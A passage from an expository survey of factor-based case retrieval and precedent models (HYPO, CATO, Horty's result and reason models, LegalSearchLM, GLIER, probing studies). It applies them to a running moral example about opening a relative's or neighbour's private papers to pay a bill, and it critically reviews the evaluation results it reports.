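A system can also do the reasoning once, when the collection is built. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that annotate each stored text with the needs it could serve. S might have the note "useful when someone has to pay a bill for a person who can't act". Such notes resemble the schemas that people form by comparing examples, and they add no work when a prompt arrives. People can also check the notes beforehand, which isn't practical with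 a rewrite produced during the search.

We don't know how much any of this would help with moral cases. The 18 benchmarks that Wei and colleagues summarise cover everyday questions, science, code, law, medicine and images, but none is about ethics. A suitable test would take prompts like F, for which people had already identified the far analogies in a collection, and count how often those cases reach the shortlist with and without rewriting. It would also have to count the near disanalogies on the shortlist, since a badly chosen rewrite could bring in more of them.

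## Matching by factors that favour one verdict or the other

People can list beforehand the facts that count, mark each stored case with the ones it contains, and compare only these marks instead of searching the text. This keeps a case's wording from affecting the comparison, but it also excludes any fact that isn't on the list. Researchers in AI and law have built programs this way since the 1980s.

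Courts need a method like this because the cases they treat as alike often look very different. Bench-Capon, in *HYPO'S Legacy*, mentions a line of judgments in which a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn all counted as relevantly similar to a car, because each was dangerous without looking it. The doctrine of precedent doesn't help courts find such distant analogies. Like the ethical demand to treat like cases alike, it doesn't define similarity, as Rissland, Ashley and Branting point out in *Case-based reasoning and law* (2006).

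### HYPO and CATO

HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s, generated arguments about American trade-secret law. Typically, one company (the plaintiff) accuses another (the defendant) of taking confidential information. HYPO's collection held 33 cases, described along 13 dimensions. A dimension is a legally significant aspect of a case whose values run from most favourable to the plaintiff to most favourable to the defendant. One dimension was the number of outsiders the plaintiff had told, with a higher number weakening the claim. Another ranked the plaintiff's security measures in eight steps. Most of the others had only one or two recognised values.

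HYPO generates arguments in three steps. One side cites the most similar past case decided in its favour. The other side points out differences and cites cases of its own, and the first side then answers. The program doesn't fit a statistical boundary between winning and losing cases, partly because 33 cases are far too few and partly because lawyers don't argue that way.

Ashley and Vincent Aleven later built CATO to teach law students to argue from cases. It uses factors instead of dimensions. A factor is a stereotypical pattern of facts that is either present or absent and always favours the same side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26 factors, 13 for each side. The plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant bribed an employee, signed a nondisclosure agreement or used deception. It is weaker if the plaintiff revealed the information in negotiations,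 or if anyone could learn it by taking the product apart. Some factors differ only slightly, such as one for when the defendant could have reverse-engineered the information and another for when the defendant actually did.

The absence of a factor usually favours neither side. For example, a defendant gains no credit for not having bribed anyone. Security measures are the one instance where both presence and absence matter, so CATO has one factor for a plaintiff who took them and another for a plaintiff who took none. A plaintiff who took only feeble precautions may have neither factor.

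CATO arranges its factors under a hierarchy of broader concerns, which lead up to five legal issues, such as whether the plaintiff kept the information secret. Bribery and deception, for example, both support the conclusion that the defendant used questionable means. If the plaintiff in a bribery case cites a precedent about deception, the defendant can object that nobody was deceived in the new case. The plaintiff can reply that bribery supports the same conclusion. A difference is more serious when no related factor makes up for it. Some factors in the hierarchy also cancel others, as a waiver of confidentiality cancels an agreement not to disclose. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tests language models on this kind of reasoning.

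Related programs have dealt with ethics. Truth-Teller explained how pairs of dilemmas about telling the truth were alike or different, and its explanations were comparable to those of undergraduates. SIROCCO retrieved past cases and principles for problems in engineering ethics. Rissland and colleagues report that switching SIROCCO's case knowledge on and off showed how much past decisions add to the meaning of general principles.

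### Coding the running example

Six factors are enough to code S, N and F. P marks a factor that favours helping, and D marks one that favours refusing. The table also includes the stored refusal to someone who wanted to read a hospitalised neighbour's papers to learn his income. Earlier sections called that case D, but here it is H to avoid confusion with the D factors. Its coding assumes that the neighbour can speak for himself.

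| Factor | S | N | F | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: the person cannot act for themselves | yes | – | yes | – |
| P2: the purpose is to meet that person's own obligation | yes | – | yes | – |
| P3: the asker is a family carer | yes | yes | – | – |
| D1: the asker would open private material without consent | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| D2: the person could be asked | – | yes | – | yes |
| D3: the purpose is curiosity | – | yes | – | yes |

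A simple measure of overlap divides the number of factors two cases share by the number that appear in either. S and F share three of four factors, so they score 3/4. S and N share two of six, so they score 1/3, even though S is closer in topic to N than to F. F and H both concern a neighbour's papers but share only one factor of five.

These numbers illustrate the method but aren't evidence that it works, because the list was written with these cases in mind. Most of the task is separating morally relevant features from surface ones, and whoever left "mother" and "email" off the list had already done that.

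HYPO uses a stricter comparison than this fraction. It ranks one stored case as more "on point" than another only if the first shares with the new case everything that the second does, and something more. When F arrives, S shares P1, P2 and D1 with it, while H shares only D1, so S ranks higher. When N arrives, S shares P3 and D1, while H shares D1, D2 and D3. Neither set contains the other, so HYPO, whose ordering is partial, doesn't rank S against H. Bench-Capon describes the same result in a real dispute about blind rivets, where a precedent that shared three dimensions with the new case did not outrank one that shared two.

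Ranking H above S for N because three is more than two would assume that every factor has the same weight. HYPO leaves the weights open and lets each side cite its own case. An assistant that has to give one answer must do more than present both cases, but it can at least report that the precedents conflict.

A later program, IBP, was designed to predict outcomes from CATO's factors grouped by issue. In a comparison that Bench-Capon reports, IBP predicted 170 outcomes correctly and 15 incorrectly, and abstained once. HYPO, which was not designed for prediction, abstained 50 times but was right in 127 of the 136 cases where it gave an answer. Both programs started from cases that people had already coded, so neither addressed the separate problem of finding the factors in ordinary text.

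### When a past case settles a new one

Precedential constraint is the limit that past decisions place on what a later decision-maker may decide. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), the philosopher John Horty describes it as a logic that constrains later courts but leaves them some freedom in new circumstances. Horty has given two versions, the result model and the reason model.

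On the result model, a past case settles a new one only if the new one is at least as strong for the same verdict. Van Woerkom (2025), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, sets out the exact condition. Applied to S, it requires "help" in a new case *X* when

- *X* has every factor for helping that S has, and
- *X* has no factor for refusing that S lacks.

F lacks P3 because the asker is a neighbour, not a family carer. It therefore fails the first test, and S doesn't bind it. S doesn't bind N either, because N lacks P1 and P2 and adds D2 and D3.

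The reason model also stores with each case the factors that were enough to justify the verdict. Suppose people helped in S because of P1 and P2, and would have done so for anyone. Their decision shows that P1 and P2 together outweigh D1. F contains P1, P2 and D1, so refusing in F would mean that D1 outweighs P1 and P2, which contradicts the decision in S. S therefore requires "help" in F.

The verdict in N remains free, because N doesn't contain P1 and P2. It would remain free even if the reason in S had been P3 alone, which N does contain, because N also has D2 and D3. Nobody weighed those factors in S, and either could justify a refusal. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model, in which the reason consists of every factor that favours the winning side.

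The next table compares overlap with constraint, using three further variations on S.

| New case | Overlap with S | Bound on the result model? | Bound if the reason was P1 and P2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A father with dementia and his gas bill (same factors as S) | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| S, but the child also wants to see who writes to her (adds D3) | 4/5 | No | No |
| S, but she consented while she was well (removes D1) | 3/4 | Yes | Yes |
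| F | 3/4 | No | Yes |
| N | 1/3 | No | No |

The case with an overlap of 4/5 is not bound by the precedent, while a case with 3/4 is. This is because overlap counts all differences equally, but whether a precedent binds depends on which side each difference favours. Consent makes the argument for helping stronger than it was in S, so nobody can use it to avoid the precedent. A high overlap is a good reason to shortlist a stored case, but it doesn't establish that the case is binding.

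The opposite mistake is to treat a case as irrelevant because it doesn't bind. On the result model, both verdicts are permissible in F, and someone may still follow S because the missing family tie seems unimportant. The model only identifies decisions that would be inconsistent with earlier ones, and Van Woerkom stresses that it isn't meant to weigh reasons for and against. It can also be used to check whether a collection of cases is consistent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example of an inconsistent collection, in which the defendant wins a case that has fewer factors for the defendant and more for the plaintiff than another case that the plaintiff won.

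#### Who decides what the reason was?

The reason model gives a more useful answer for F, but it needs information that a bare verdict doesn't contain. Judges usually write down their reasons, but someone who marks S "help" on a form hasn't said whether a neighbour would have got the same answer.

Even when a court writes down its reason for a decision, a later court may reinterpret it. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, imagines a court that rules in favour of an airline passenger with a leashed dog because it is an assistance animal. A later court faces an unleashed assistance dog and wants to side with the airline, so it reads the first decision as having depended on the leash as well. Mullins shows that if courts may always do this, the reason model collapses into the result model, because any fact that favoured the winning side in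 an old case can later be treated as necessary to the decision.

Anyone reluctant to help a neighbour can make the same move against F by saying afterwards that the family tie was part of the reason in S. Mullins would treat this reinterpretation as a constrained form of overruling, not as ordinary distinguishing. People compiling a collection of moral cases could follow that approach by asking for reasons when a verdict is given and recording any later narrowing as a change to the precedent.

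### Comparing one issue at a time

Twenty-six factors allow 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million, so under the result model a court can nearly always escape a precedent by finding a factor that differs. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, proposes comparing cases one issue at a time. No issue depends on more than five considerations, which allows at most 32 combinations per issue, and he estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle all the issues.

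Bench-Capon's example uses a real case about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The court held that the recipe could be a trade secret even though others could easily duplicate it, and Bench-Capon thinks the owner's security measures outweighed the ease of copying. He applies the ruling to an invented dispute in which the defendant bribed an employee. The lemonade case involved no bribery; the complaint was a breach of confidence. That difference can defeat the precedent if whole cases are compared, but it is irrelevant if the question is only whether information that is easy to copy can still be valuable.

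The running example can be divided in a similar way. Suppose a system should help only if both of these questions get the answer yes:

- May the asker act for this person? P1 and P3 count in favour, and D2 counts against.
- Does the purpose justify opening the material? P2 counts in favour, and D1 and D3 count against.

In S, nothing counts against the asker on the first question, and P2 outweighs D1 on the second. In F, nothing counts against the neighbour on the first question, since the man can't be asked, and P2 again competes with D1 on the second. S settles that conflict even on the result model, so the verdict on F is "help". In N, P3 competes with D2 on the first question, and no stored case resolves that conflict. But on the second question, D1 and D3 favour refusing and nothing favours helping, so the verdict is "refuse" whatever the answer to the first.

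This result is better than the one from comparing whole cases, but it depends on how the factors are grouped. Placing P3 beside P1 implies that a family tie is one of several ways to gain the right to step in. Someone who thinks that only relatives may open private papers would put P3 under the second question, and S would no longer settle F on the result model. Grouping factors into issues reduces the number of precedents needed because whoever groups them makes some moral decisions in advance.

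### Cases that strain a fixed list

None of the six factors records a promise, so the earlier variant of S, in which the child had promised never to read the mother's email, gets the same code as S. Both models of constraint will therefore require the system to help, which is the wrong verdict, without indicating any doubt. Lists of legal factors have had similar gaps. Twelve of CATO's 26 factors correspond to nothing in HYPO's 13 dimensions, and Bench-Capon attributes such growth to the larger collection of cases, which had risen from 33 to 148.

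The obvious reply is to add a factor, D4, for a broken promise, but someone must then decide how to code the old cases. Van Woerkom's version of the result model allows a factor to be unknown as well as present or absent, and a new case doesn't have to match a factor that is unknown in the stored case. S would therefore still bind the promise case if D4 were coded as unknown in S, but not if it were coded as absent.

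Bench-Capon warns that it may be a mistake to read new factors back into old judgments. For instance, the 1925 US Supreme Court decision that created an exception to the warrant requirement for car searches did not mention privacy, which became important in later cases. For short moral cases, though, recording the factor as absent seems right. People who judged S presumably assumed there was no such promise, because they would have expected the description to mention it.

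An assistant should be more cautious when a new prompt leaves relevant factors unknown. If someone asks only "May I open my mother's email to pay her bill?", the assistant can't tell whether P1 or D2 applies. Under van Woerkom's definition, S binds that prompt only once the facts that supported helping in S are known to hold there too. The assistant could ask whether the mother can deal with the bill herself.

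#### Facts that come in degrees

Dementia can be mild, so a coder who must mark P1 as present or absent has to pick a threshold, and that choice stays fixed in the later comparison. CATO's factor for information that the defendant could have reverse-engineered has the same problem. Reverse-engineering might take a glance at the product or many years of expert work, and Bench-Capon notes that with enough effort nearly anything qualifies.

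Horty and others have therefore returned to dimensions. In van Woerkom's version, a past case binds a new one only if the new one is at least as strong on every dimension that supported the verdict. Suppose people rate the owner's incapacity from 0 to 10, and the mother in S scores 6. S can then bind a case that scores 7 but not one that scores 5.

Using degrees still requires judgement. The man in F, who is in a coma, might score 10, but the asker has a weaker relationship with him than a son or daughter would. F is then stronger than S on one dimension and weaker on another, and under the result model the first can't make up for the second. Bench-Capon discusses a similar conflict in car searches, where greater urgency favours searching without a warrant and a greater expectation of privacy counts against it. Somebody has to weigh the two in cases between the extremes.

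There is little evidence so far that letting factors vary by degree improves predictions. One program that did this got 31 of 32 trade-secret cases right, compared with 29 for an earlier version with yes-or-no factors. The newer program reached 31 only after its developers corrected the factors for two of the cases.

#### Factors that change one another

Both models assume that a factor favours the same side whatever else is true. Van Woerkom shows how this assumption can fail with an example from Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor. Rain is a reason not to go jogging and so is heat, but someone might enjoy jogging in warm rain. A model that had stored "too hot, stayed at home" would wrongly require staying at home when it is hot and raining. This is an example of the holism about reasons discussed earlier.

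It also affects N. H is a refusal based on D1, D2 and D3, and N has all three. But N also has P3, which the list treats as a reason to help, so H doesn't bind N. If prying by one's own child is a worse breach of trust, the family tie should make refusal more clearly right, yet it is what keeps H from binding N.

One remedy is to define the factor more narrowly. If P3 applied only when the asker needs access to provide care, N would lose it. N would then have the same factors as H, and H would require a refusal on both models. Another remedy is to add a rule that curiosity cancels P3, as a waiver cancels a nondisclosure agreement in CATO's hierarchy. Either remedy works for this pair, but people usually discover such an interaction only after a case has been decided wrongly.

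#### A list from one community

HYPO's cases came from several American states and from dates between 1845 and 1980, but the program took no account of which court had decided them or when. Donald Berman and Carole Hafner criticised this, and also criticised HYPO for leaving out the purposes that laws serve. In response, later programs linked each factor to a value it promotes and let different audiences rank the values differently. One group might rank a sick person's privacy above keeping the electricity on, while another does the reverse. The two groups could use the same list of factors and still reach opposite verdicts on S. Formal work has also begun to represent time and jurisdiction, as in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*. A collection of moral cases could likewise record who gave each verdict and when.

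Ranking values helps with disagreements about how much each factor counts, but not with disagreements about which factors count, which was Caputo's worry about dimensions chosen by experts. A community that sees nothing special in a family tie would delete P3, leaving S with P1, P2 and D1, the same factors as F. S would then bind F even on the result model, although the text of both cases was unchanged.

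## Finding the factors in ordinary text

Comparing factors is quick once the cases are coded, but a person or program first has to read each description and decide which factors it contains. S contains the word "dementia" and F contains "coma", and a coder has to recognise that both indicate P1, "the person cannot act for themselves". In the 1990s people did this by hand. Language models can now do much of it, but they make mistakes that are hard to notice afterwards.

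### Two ethics programs that relied on human coders

Truth-Teller compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes one such pair. Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months too old and must decide whether to ignore it.

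The program worked from hand-coded versions of these stories, not from their text. The code recorded who might tell the truth, who would hear it, who else would be affected and how these people were related, with about 80 relationships to choose from. It also listed the possible actions and the reasons for each. All the reasons belonged to a hierarchy headed by fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. The program then compared the stories in four steps.

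1. **Alignment.** The program pairs reasons that are identical or share a heading. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules, so both men have a reason of fairness to speak up. Terry could also set the children an example of honesty. Victor has no matching reason, so the program marks this as a difference.
2. **Qualification.** It tags each reason with the trust and duty involved, how critical the consequences are, whether the reason is altruistic and whether a principle supports it. Fairness counts for more in Victor's case because a lawyer owes a client more than a coach owes rival teams.
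3. **Marshalling.** It decides whether the dilemmas are comparable and selects the points worth making. Here it argues both ways, that Victor has the stronger case for honesty and that Terry does.
4. **Interpretation.** It writes the result in English.

One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it ranks higher on at least one of the other tags and lower on none. Like HYPO's ordering of precedents, this rule leaves many pairs unranked. The program can also stop comparing two cases when the consequences are critical. In one dilemma, a murderer has asked Josh for the address of his last surviving ex-wife. When the program compares this case with Victor's, it reports that a life is at stake and that the two cases are hard to compare.

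Five professional ethicists graded 20 of the program's comparisons, on randomly selected pairs of cases, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. Two comparisons written by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor, were mixed in. On a scale from 1 to 10, the program's comparisons averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context, while the human ones averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker human text on all three measures. However, two human texts are too few to set a standard, and they covered different pairs of cases from the program's.

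Several of the ethicists objected that the program treated every coded fact as fixed and never tested the effect of changing one. They also distrusted matches made high in the hierarchy. One questioned whether improving one's professional status and making money are alike merely because both "produce benefit". Any coding scheme with general headings has this problem, because headings that are too broad match every pair of cases, while overly narrow ones never match "dementia" with "coma".

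#### Learning what a principle covers from past decisions

The second program, SIROCCO, did retrieve cases. McLaren and Ashley (1999), in *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, introduced it as a tool to help engineers and students find decided cases and sections of ethics codes that bear on a new situation. Principles in such codes are too abstract for a program to apply by deduction, but experts explaining a decision often say which facts made a principle relevant. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, treats these links between facts and principles as definitions by example, or extensional definitions, which collect the facts to which people have applied a principle. An intensional definition would instead state the conditions for applying it.

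Suppose the people who judged S had cited the principle "act for those who can't act for themselves" and linked it to the mother's dementia, and others had linked it to a stroke in another case. The principle would then have a growing list of facts attached to it. A program that recognised a coma as the same kind of fact could get from F to the principle, and then to S.

McLaren tested the idea in two ways. In an ablation, which removes one part of a system to measure its contribution, SIROCCO without the links was worse at predicting the relevant principles and past cases. The complete program also outperformed a full-text search program that had no such information. The ablation is better evidence for the links, because SIROCCO's advantage over full-text search may come partly from its use of people's interpretations of each case, where full-text search used only the words as written.

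To prepare for that reading, McLaren and Ashley first studied hundreds of ethics opinions, as they describe in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*. They had to invent a restricted language for describing cases and build a web tool to make the coding more consistent. They also tested how sensitive retrieval was to small variations in how a case was described, which matters because two coders can describe the same events differently. A few experts could code a collection of moral cases this way, but an assistant would also need every new prompt coded within seconds.

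### Generating the elements of a crime

Experts can write the list of factors and have a language model code the cases. Kim, Lee and Hwang (2025) did this for Korean criminal law in *LEGALSEARCHLM*. Five lawyers spent a total of 70 hours, at about $250 an hour, organising offences into categories and listing the facts that matter for each. GPT-4o then coded about 170,000 cases using 102 factors with 443 possible values. The lawyers' time cost about $17,500, which is cheap for a collection of that size, but they did not check whether individual pairs of cases were really alike.

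Kim and colleagues test retrieval under two definitions of relevance. Under the standard one, two cases are relevant if they involve the same offence under the same provision. One query concerns a defendant who sold doctored sexual images online, so relevant cases must also involve fabricated images, distribution and a profit motive. If the defendant posted such images without seeking money, or sold real footage filmed in secret, the offence is different and the case is a near disanalogy to the query.

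The stricter definition adds details that could change the judgment or sentence, such as how many images the defendant sold or whether the court accepted a plea of self-defence. Some of these details come from the court's reasoning and conclusions, which a new moral prompt doesn't have, so only part of the definition would apply to it.

LegalSearchLM, the retrieval model, takes a query and generates legal elements likely to appear in a relevant case. It can only generate sequences of words that occur in the collection, so everything it produces leads to at least one stored case. If it begins with a date, it can only continue with text that follows that date in some judgment, and most of the relevant cases can no longer be retrieved. Kim and colleagues therefore trained it on elements rewritten to begin with a legally informative word. They didn't need matched pairs of cases, because the model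 learned to generate each case's own elements, which another language model had extracted.

The scores below are the share of the first five results that are relevant. SAILER is an embedding model trained on legal documents, Contriever is an embedding model trained on general text, and BM25 counts shared words.

| Method | Same offence | Same detailed factors |
|---|---|---|
| LegalSearchLM | 0.68 | 0.35 |
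| SAILER | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| BM25 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Contriever | 0.48 | 0.01 |

Generating elements clearly helps find cases involving the same offence. KELLER, which breaks cases into crimes and supporting facts and compares them piece by piece, scored slightly higher (0.70). Kim and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because KELLER processes each case several times. On the detailed factors, which are closer to the ones that decide moral cases, LegalSearchLM was hardly better than counting words. In seven of the eight crime categories, the two methods scored the same to two decimal places.

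More encouragingly, learning to pick out what matters in a case seems to transfer from one kind of crime to another. A version trained only on sexual offences did almost as well on embezzlement, traffic and employment cases as the version trained on everything. It also beat, by more than 15%, a similar model trained on all the crime types to generate random passages instead of legal elements.

A far analogy would still be difficult for this design, because the generated words have to occur in the stored text. Courts describe the elements of a crime in set phrases, but people asking for help use their own words. Given F, the model would have to produce wording found in S, such as "dementia", although nothing in F suggests it. Storing S with a standard phrase like "cannot manage own affairs" would solve this, but that means coding the collection after all.

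### Inferring the charge first

Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *GLIER*, follow an order closer to a lawyer's. Their model reads a query about a Chinese criminal case, decides which charge applies and then infers the elements that support it:

P(charge, elements | query) = P(charge | query) × P(elements | query, charge)

In one query, after a quarrel on the phone, a group of men carry machetes and steel pipes into a restaurant, smash the counters and injure two diners. The charge is affray, and the elements include an armed brawl, several participants and a disturbance of public order. If the model predicts the charge first, it is less likely to list, say, violent details as elements of a property crime. When Li and colleagues had the model predict the charge and elements separately, the results were slightly worse.

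A different language model had coded the stored cases in advance, with four to six elements each. It was instructed to leave out the punishment so that the system would match cases by their facts instead. A small neural network then ranks the stored cases using five numbers: the model's confidence in the charge, its confidence in the elements, whether the charge matches, the share of elements that match, and the BM25 score.

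The main test had 55,192 candidate cases. Li and colleagues report mean average precision (MAP), which is higher the nearer the relevant cases are to the top of the list, with a maximum of 100. GLIER scored 76.6, KELLER 76.2 and SAILER 73.6. On an older and smaller collection, GLIER's MAP was below KELLER's (58.6 against 61.8), but it placed a relevant case in the top three for 95.5% of queries, compared with 83.8% for KELLER. The top-three difference is less impressive than it looks, because 95.5% is 21 of only 22 queries. KELLER's 83.8% isn't a possible score on 22 queries, so it probably comes from a different set.

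Removing signals one group at a time shows what the inferred law contributes.

| Signals used for ranking | MAP |
|---|---|
| Charge, elements and BM25 | 76.6 |
| Charge and BM25 | 73.6 |
| Elements and BM25 | 60.2 |
| BM25 alone | 58.4 |
| Charge and elements | 50.2 |

Legal features alone do worse than shared words alone. A charge sorts cases into broad groups and is little help in finding which of two hundred thefts most resembles the new one, whereas BM25 responds to particular details. Combining legal features with shared words works far better than using either alone. The elements, which correspond most closely to factors, add only three points once the charge is known.

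A stored case ranks much lower if its charge doesn't match. Li and colleagues regard this as sound legal logic, and it is if the model has inferred the right charge. If it has inferred the wrong one, the best precedents all drop in the ranking. Moral requests don't come with charges, and any substitute would have to be chosen carefully. If a model filed S under "caring for a relative" and F under "entering someone's home", the first comparison would separate them.

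### Facts, reasons and statutes in Indian judgments

A system can divide a judgment into parts by their function, or rhetorical role, instead of inferring factors. These parts include the facts, the parties' arguments, the statutes, the discussion of earlier cases and the *ratio*, or reasons for the decision. Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval Using Lexical, Semantic, and Rhetorical Role*, searched Indian judgments by comparing these parts. A stored judgment counted as relevant if the query judgment had cited it. The table also includes TF-IDF, another way of weighting shared words.

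| What the search compares | Share of relevant cases in the top ten | MAP (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons with reasons | 16% | 0.094 |
| Facts with facts | 20% | 0.116 |
| Discussions of earlier cases | 20% | 0.126 |
| Several roles combined | 26% | 0.157 |
| Full text, BM25 | 22% | 0.149 |
| Full text, TF-IDF | 57% | 0.438 |

Combining roles finds more relevant cases than using any single role. It may also beat full-text search with BM25, but full-text search with TF-IDF found more than twice as many relevant cases as the combined roles did. The combined roles were scored on a somewhat different test set, which can hardly explain so large a gap. The paper's abstract says that combining roles beats full-text search, but its conclusion says that role-based search did not outperform full text.

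Sha and colleagues then compared the cited judgments with hard negatives, which closely resembled the query but were not cited in it. They scored how much each kind of match contributed to the overall similarity. Matching statutes scored 1.65 among the cited judgments and 1.67 among the hard negatives, so sharing a statute did not indicate relevance. Matching facts mattered most among the hard negatives, while matching reasons mattered most among the cited judgments.

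One of the six factors coded earlier, D1 (opening private material without consent), behaves like a statute. It is present and morally relevant in S, N, F and H (the stored refusal to a curious neighbour), but because all four share it, it can't help to choose between them. The finding about reasons is harder to use, because a user's request contains facts but no reasoned decision, so someone would have to predict the reasons before searching for them.

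#### From 0.97 to 0.14

One of the study's rerankers, models that re-sort a list of candidates, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 in internal validation but only 0.14 in the official evaluation. In this measure, a query scores 1 if the first relevant case is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the scores are averaged over all queries.

The training and validation data had, on average, about six relevant judgments and six hard negatives per query, so a random order would already score about 0.70. In the official test, the reranker had to sort 200 candidates, of which only about four were relevant. A model that can tell a cited judgment from a few similar ones may still fail to find it among 200 candidates.

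A second reranker failed for a different reason. It was trained on labels written by Google's Gemini to judge whether the reasons in a stored case supported the facts of the new one. It achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.82 on further Gemini labels, but did slightly worse than BM25 at finding the judgments that courts had cited. Some of the cases it preferred may have been good precedents that nobody cited. Even so, the high score measured its agreement with Gemini rather than with the courts.

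The final system chained several of these methods and had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.61, while plain TF-IDF had scored 0.74 on the same test collection. Sha and colleagues knew that TF-IDF was stronger, but they had built the later stages on BM25 and kept it for continuity with their earlier experiments.

### Readable from the inside, but not necessarily used

A language model may register the factors in a description without being asked to list them. To check this, Zhang and Ashley looked for all 26 CATO factors inside three small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Language models generated nearly 7,000 short passages that each expressed a chosen factor and about 900 that expressed none. A human reader checked a sample of 220 and agreed with 98.6% of the labels.

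As a model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Zhang and Ashley trained probes for every factor. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict whether the factor is present. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a passage with the factor gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On new passages, the best probe for each factor reached an AUC of at least 0.998 in all three models.

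They also broke the activations into tens of thousands of candidate features using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time. The single best feature for each factor gave an average AUC of about 0.95, and the best five gave almost 0.99, compared with about 0.55 for five random features. In one model, the same feature was the best indicator both that others *could* have reverse-engineered a product and that the defendant did. The moral equivalent would be a single feature for both "the mother could be asked" and "the mother was asked", even though these two facts may call for opposite verdicts.

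The probes' scores are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. A classifier that saw only words and pairs of neighbouring words did almost as well, so the passages may have been easy to sort by vocabulary. Zhang and Ashley propose a harder test using contrasting passages that keep the wording but change the legal facts, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

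Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses the factor. The researcher trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, and the model's later steps may weight the activations differently than the probe does. Suppose the internal state is two numbers, (*x*, *y*), where *x* is 1 if the owner cannot act and *y* is 1 if the request involves private email. A probe that reads *x* detects incapacity perfectly. But if the model's answer depends only on *y*, and it refuses whenever *y* is 1, changing *x* never changes its answer. The model would refuse S even though its activations recorded the dementia.

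Testing whether a model uses a factor requires suppressing or amplifying the feature while the model is working and checking whether the answer changes. Zhang and Ashley leave such experiments to future work. Probes could still help code text for factors, since a classifier that reliably detects P1 from activations is useful whether or not the model uses P1 to reach its answer.

### Leaving the stored cases uncoded

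The design in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* keeps the stored cases as ordinary text and gives each one its own language-model agent, so nobody has to recode the cases when the list of factors grows. If a new case's factors include a broken promise, each agent then looks for promises in its own case.

An agent first checks whether the new case has every factor in its stored case. If so, the stored case is relevant, and the agent reports its factors. A formal argument procedure then starts with a default verdict. A relevant case with the opposite verdict can attack the default, and a relevant case with the default verdict and more factors can attack that case in turn. The default stands if every attack on it is answered.

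In the paper's credit card example, a bank rejected one applicant with a limited credit history and approved another who had a limited history and a low income but also long, stable employment. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The approved case is excluded because it contains facts that are missing from the new one. The rejected case applies, so the new applicant is rejected whichever verdict was the default. This coverage rule is so strict that, on the six-factor coding, S would be excluded for F simply because the neighbour isn't a family carer.

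The experiment used ten credit factors and invented applications, with 50 sets of ten stored cases. The right answer was the one the formal procedure would produce from perfectly coded cases, so the test measures faithful coding rather than good judgement. In the comparison condition, the model received all the cases in one prompt and predicted the outcome directly. The next table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the two possible defaults.

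| Factors in the new case | Expected share of stored cases that are relevant | Agents and formal argument | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 35% | 57% |
| 7 | 13% | 45% | 66% |
| 8 | 25% | 70% | 54% |
| 9 | 50% | 84% | 48% |
| 10 | 100% | 97% | 49% |

The paper concludes that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. The second column suggests a simpler explanation. A stored case is relevant only if all its factors appear in the new case, and the probability of this is about 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ when *n* of the ten factors are present. At ten factors every stored case is relevant, so an agent that always answers "yes" is right every time. The paper reports that the agents did lean towards "yes", which does no harm at ten factors but causes many errors at six. Real prompts resemble the top row, since most stored cases are irrelevant to any given request.

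The models also made errors in coding the factors. Even when a stored case was relevant, they extracted exactly the right factors only about 80% of the time, although the descriptions had been written using those factors.

### The case that never reaches the list

A model's coding errors are harder to correct when it misses a factor than when it reports one that isn't there. A falsely reported factor may put a wrong case on the shortlist, where a relevance judge can read and reject it, but a missed factor may keep the right case off the shortlist, leaving the judge no reason to suspect that it exists.

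Suppose someone rewrites F as "My neighbour hasn't woken up since the accident. May I look through his papers to pay his rent?" A coder who misses the incapacity records P2 and D1 but not P1. S was binding on F because P1 and P2 together outweighed D1, so without P1 it no longer binds. If the search requires a match for P1, it won't return S at all. An embedding search might also rank S low, but S would still be in the ranking, and a longer list of results could include it.

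Small error rates compound quickly under such a filter. If a match requires three factors and the model detects each with probability 0.9, independently in both texts, the filter keeps the right case with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If people have checked the codes of the stored cases, errors can occur only in coding the new prompt, and the probability rises to 0.9³, or about 73%.

The usual quality checks can miss omissions. Two law students reviewed the elements extracted for GLIER and found that 82% were correct. That figure measures precision and does not show how many elements the model left out. Sha and colleagues could count the relevant judgments their system missed only because they could identify them from citations. Of 1,727 relevant pairs, 1,318 remained after the first stage of the final system, 1,093 remained after the second, and 492 reached the final lists. The later stages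 could not recover the 409 pairs that the first had dropped.

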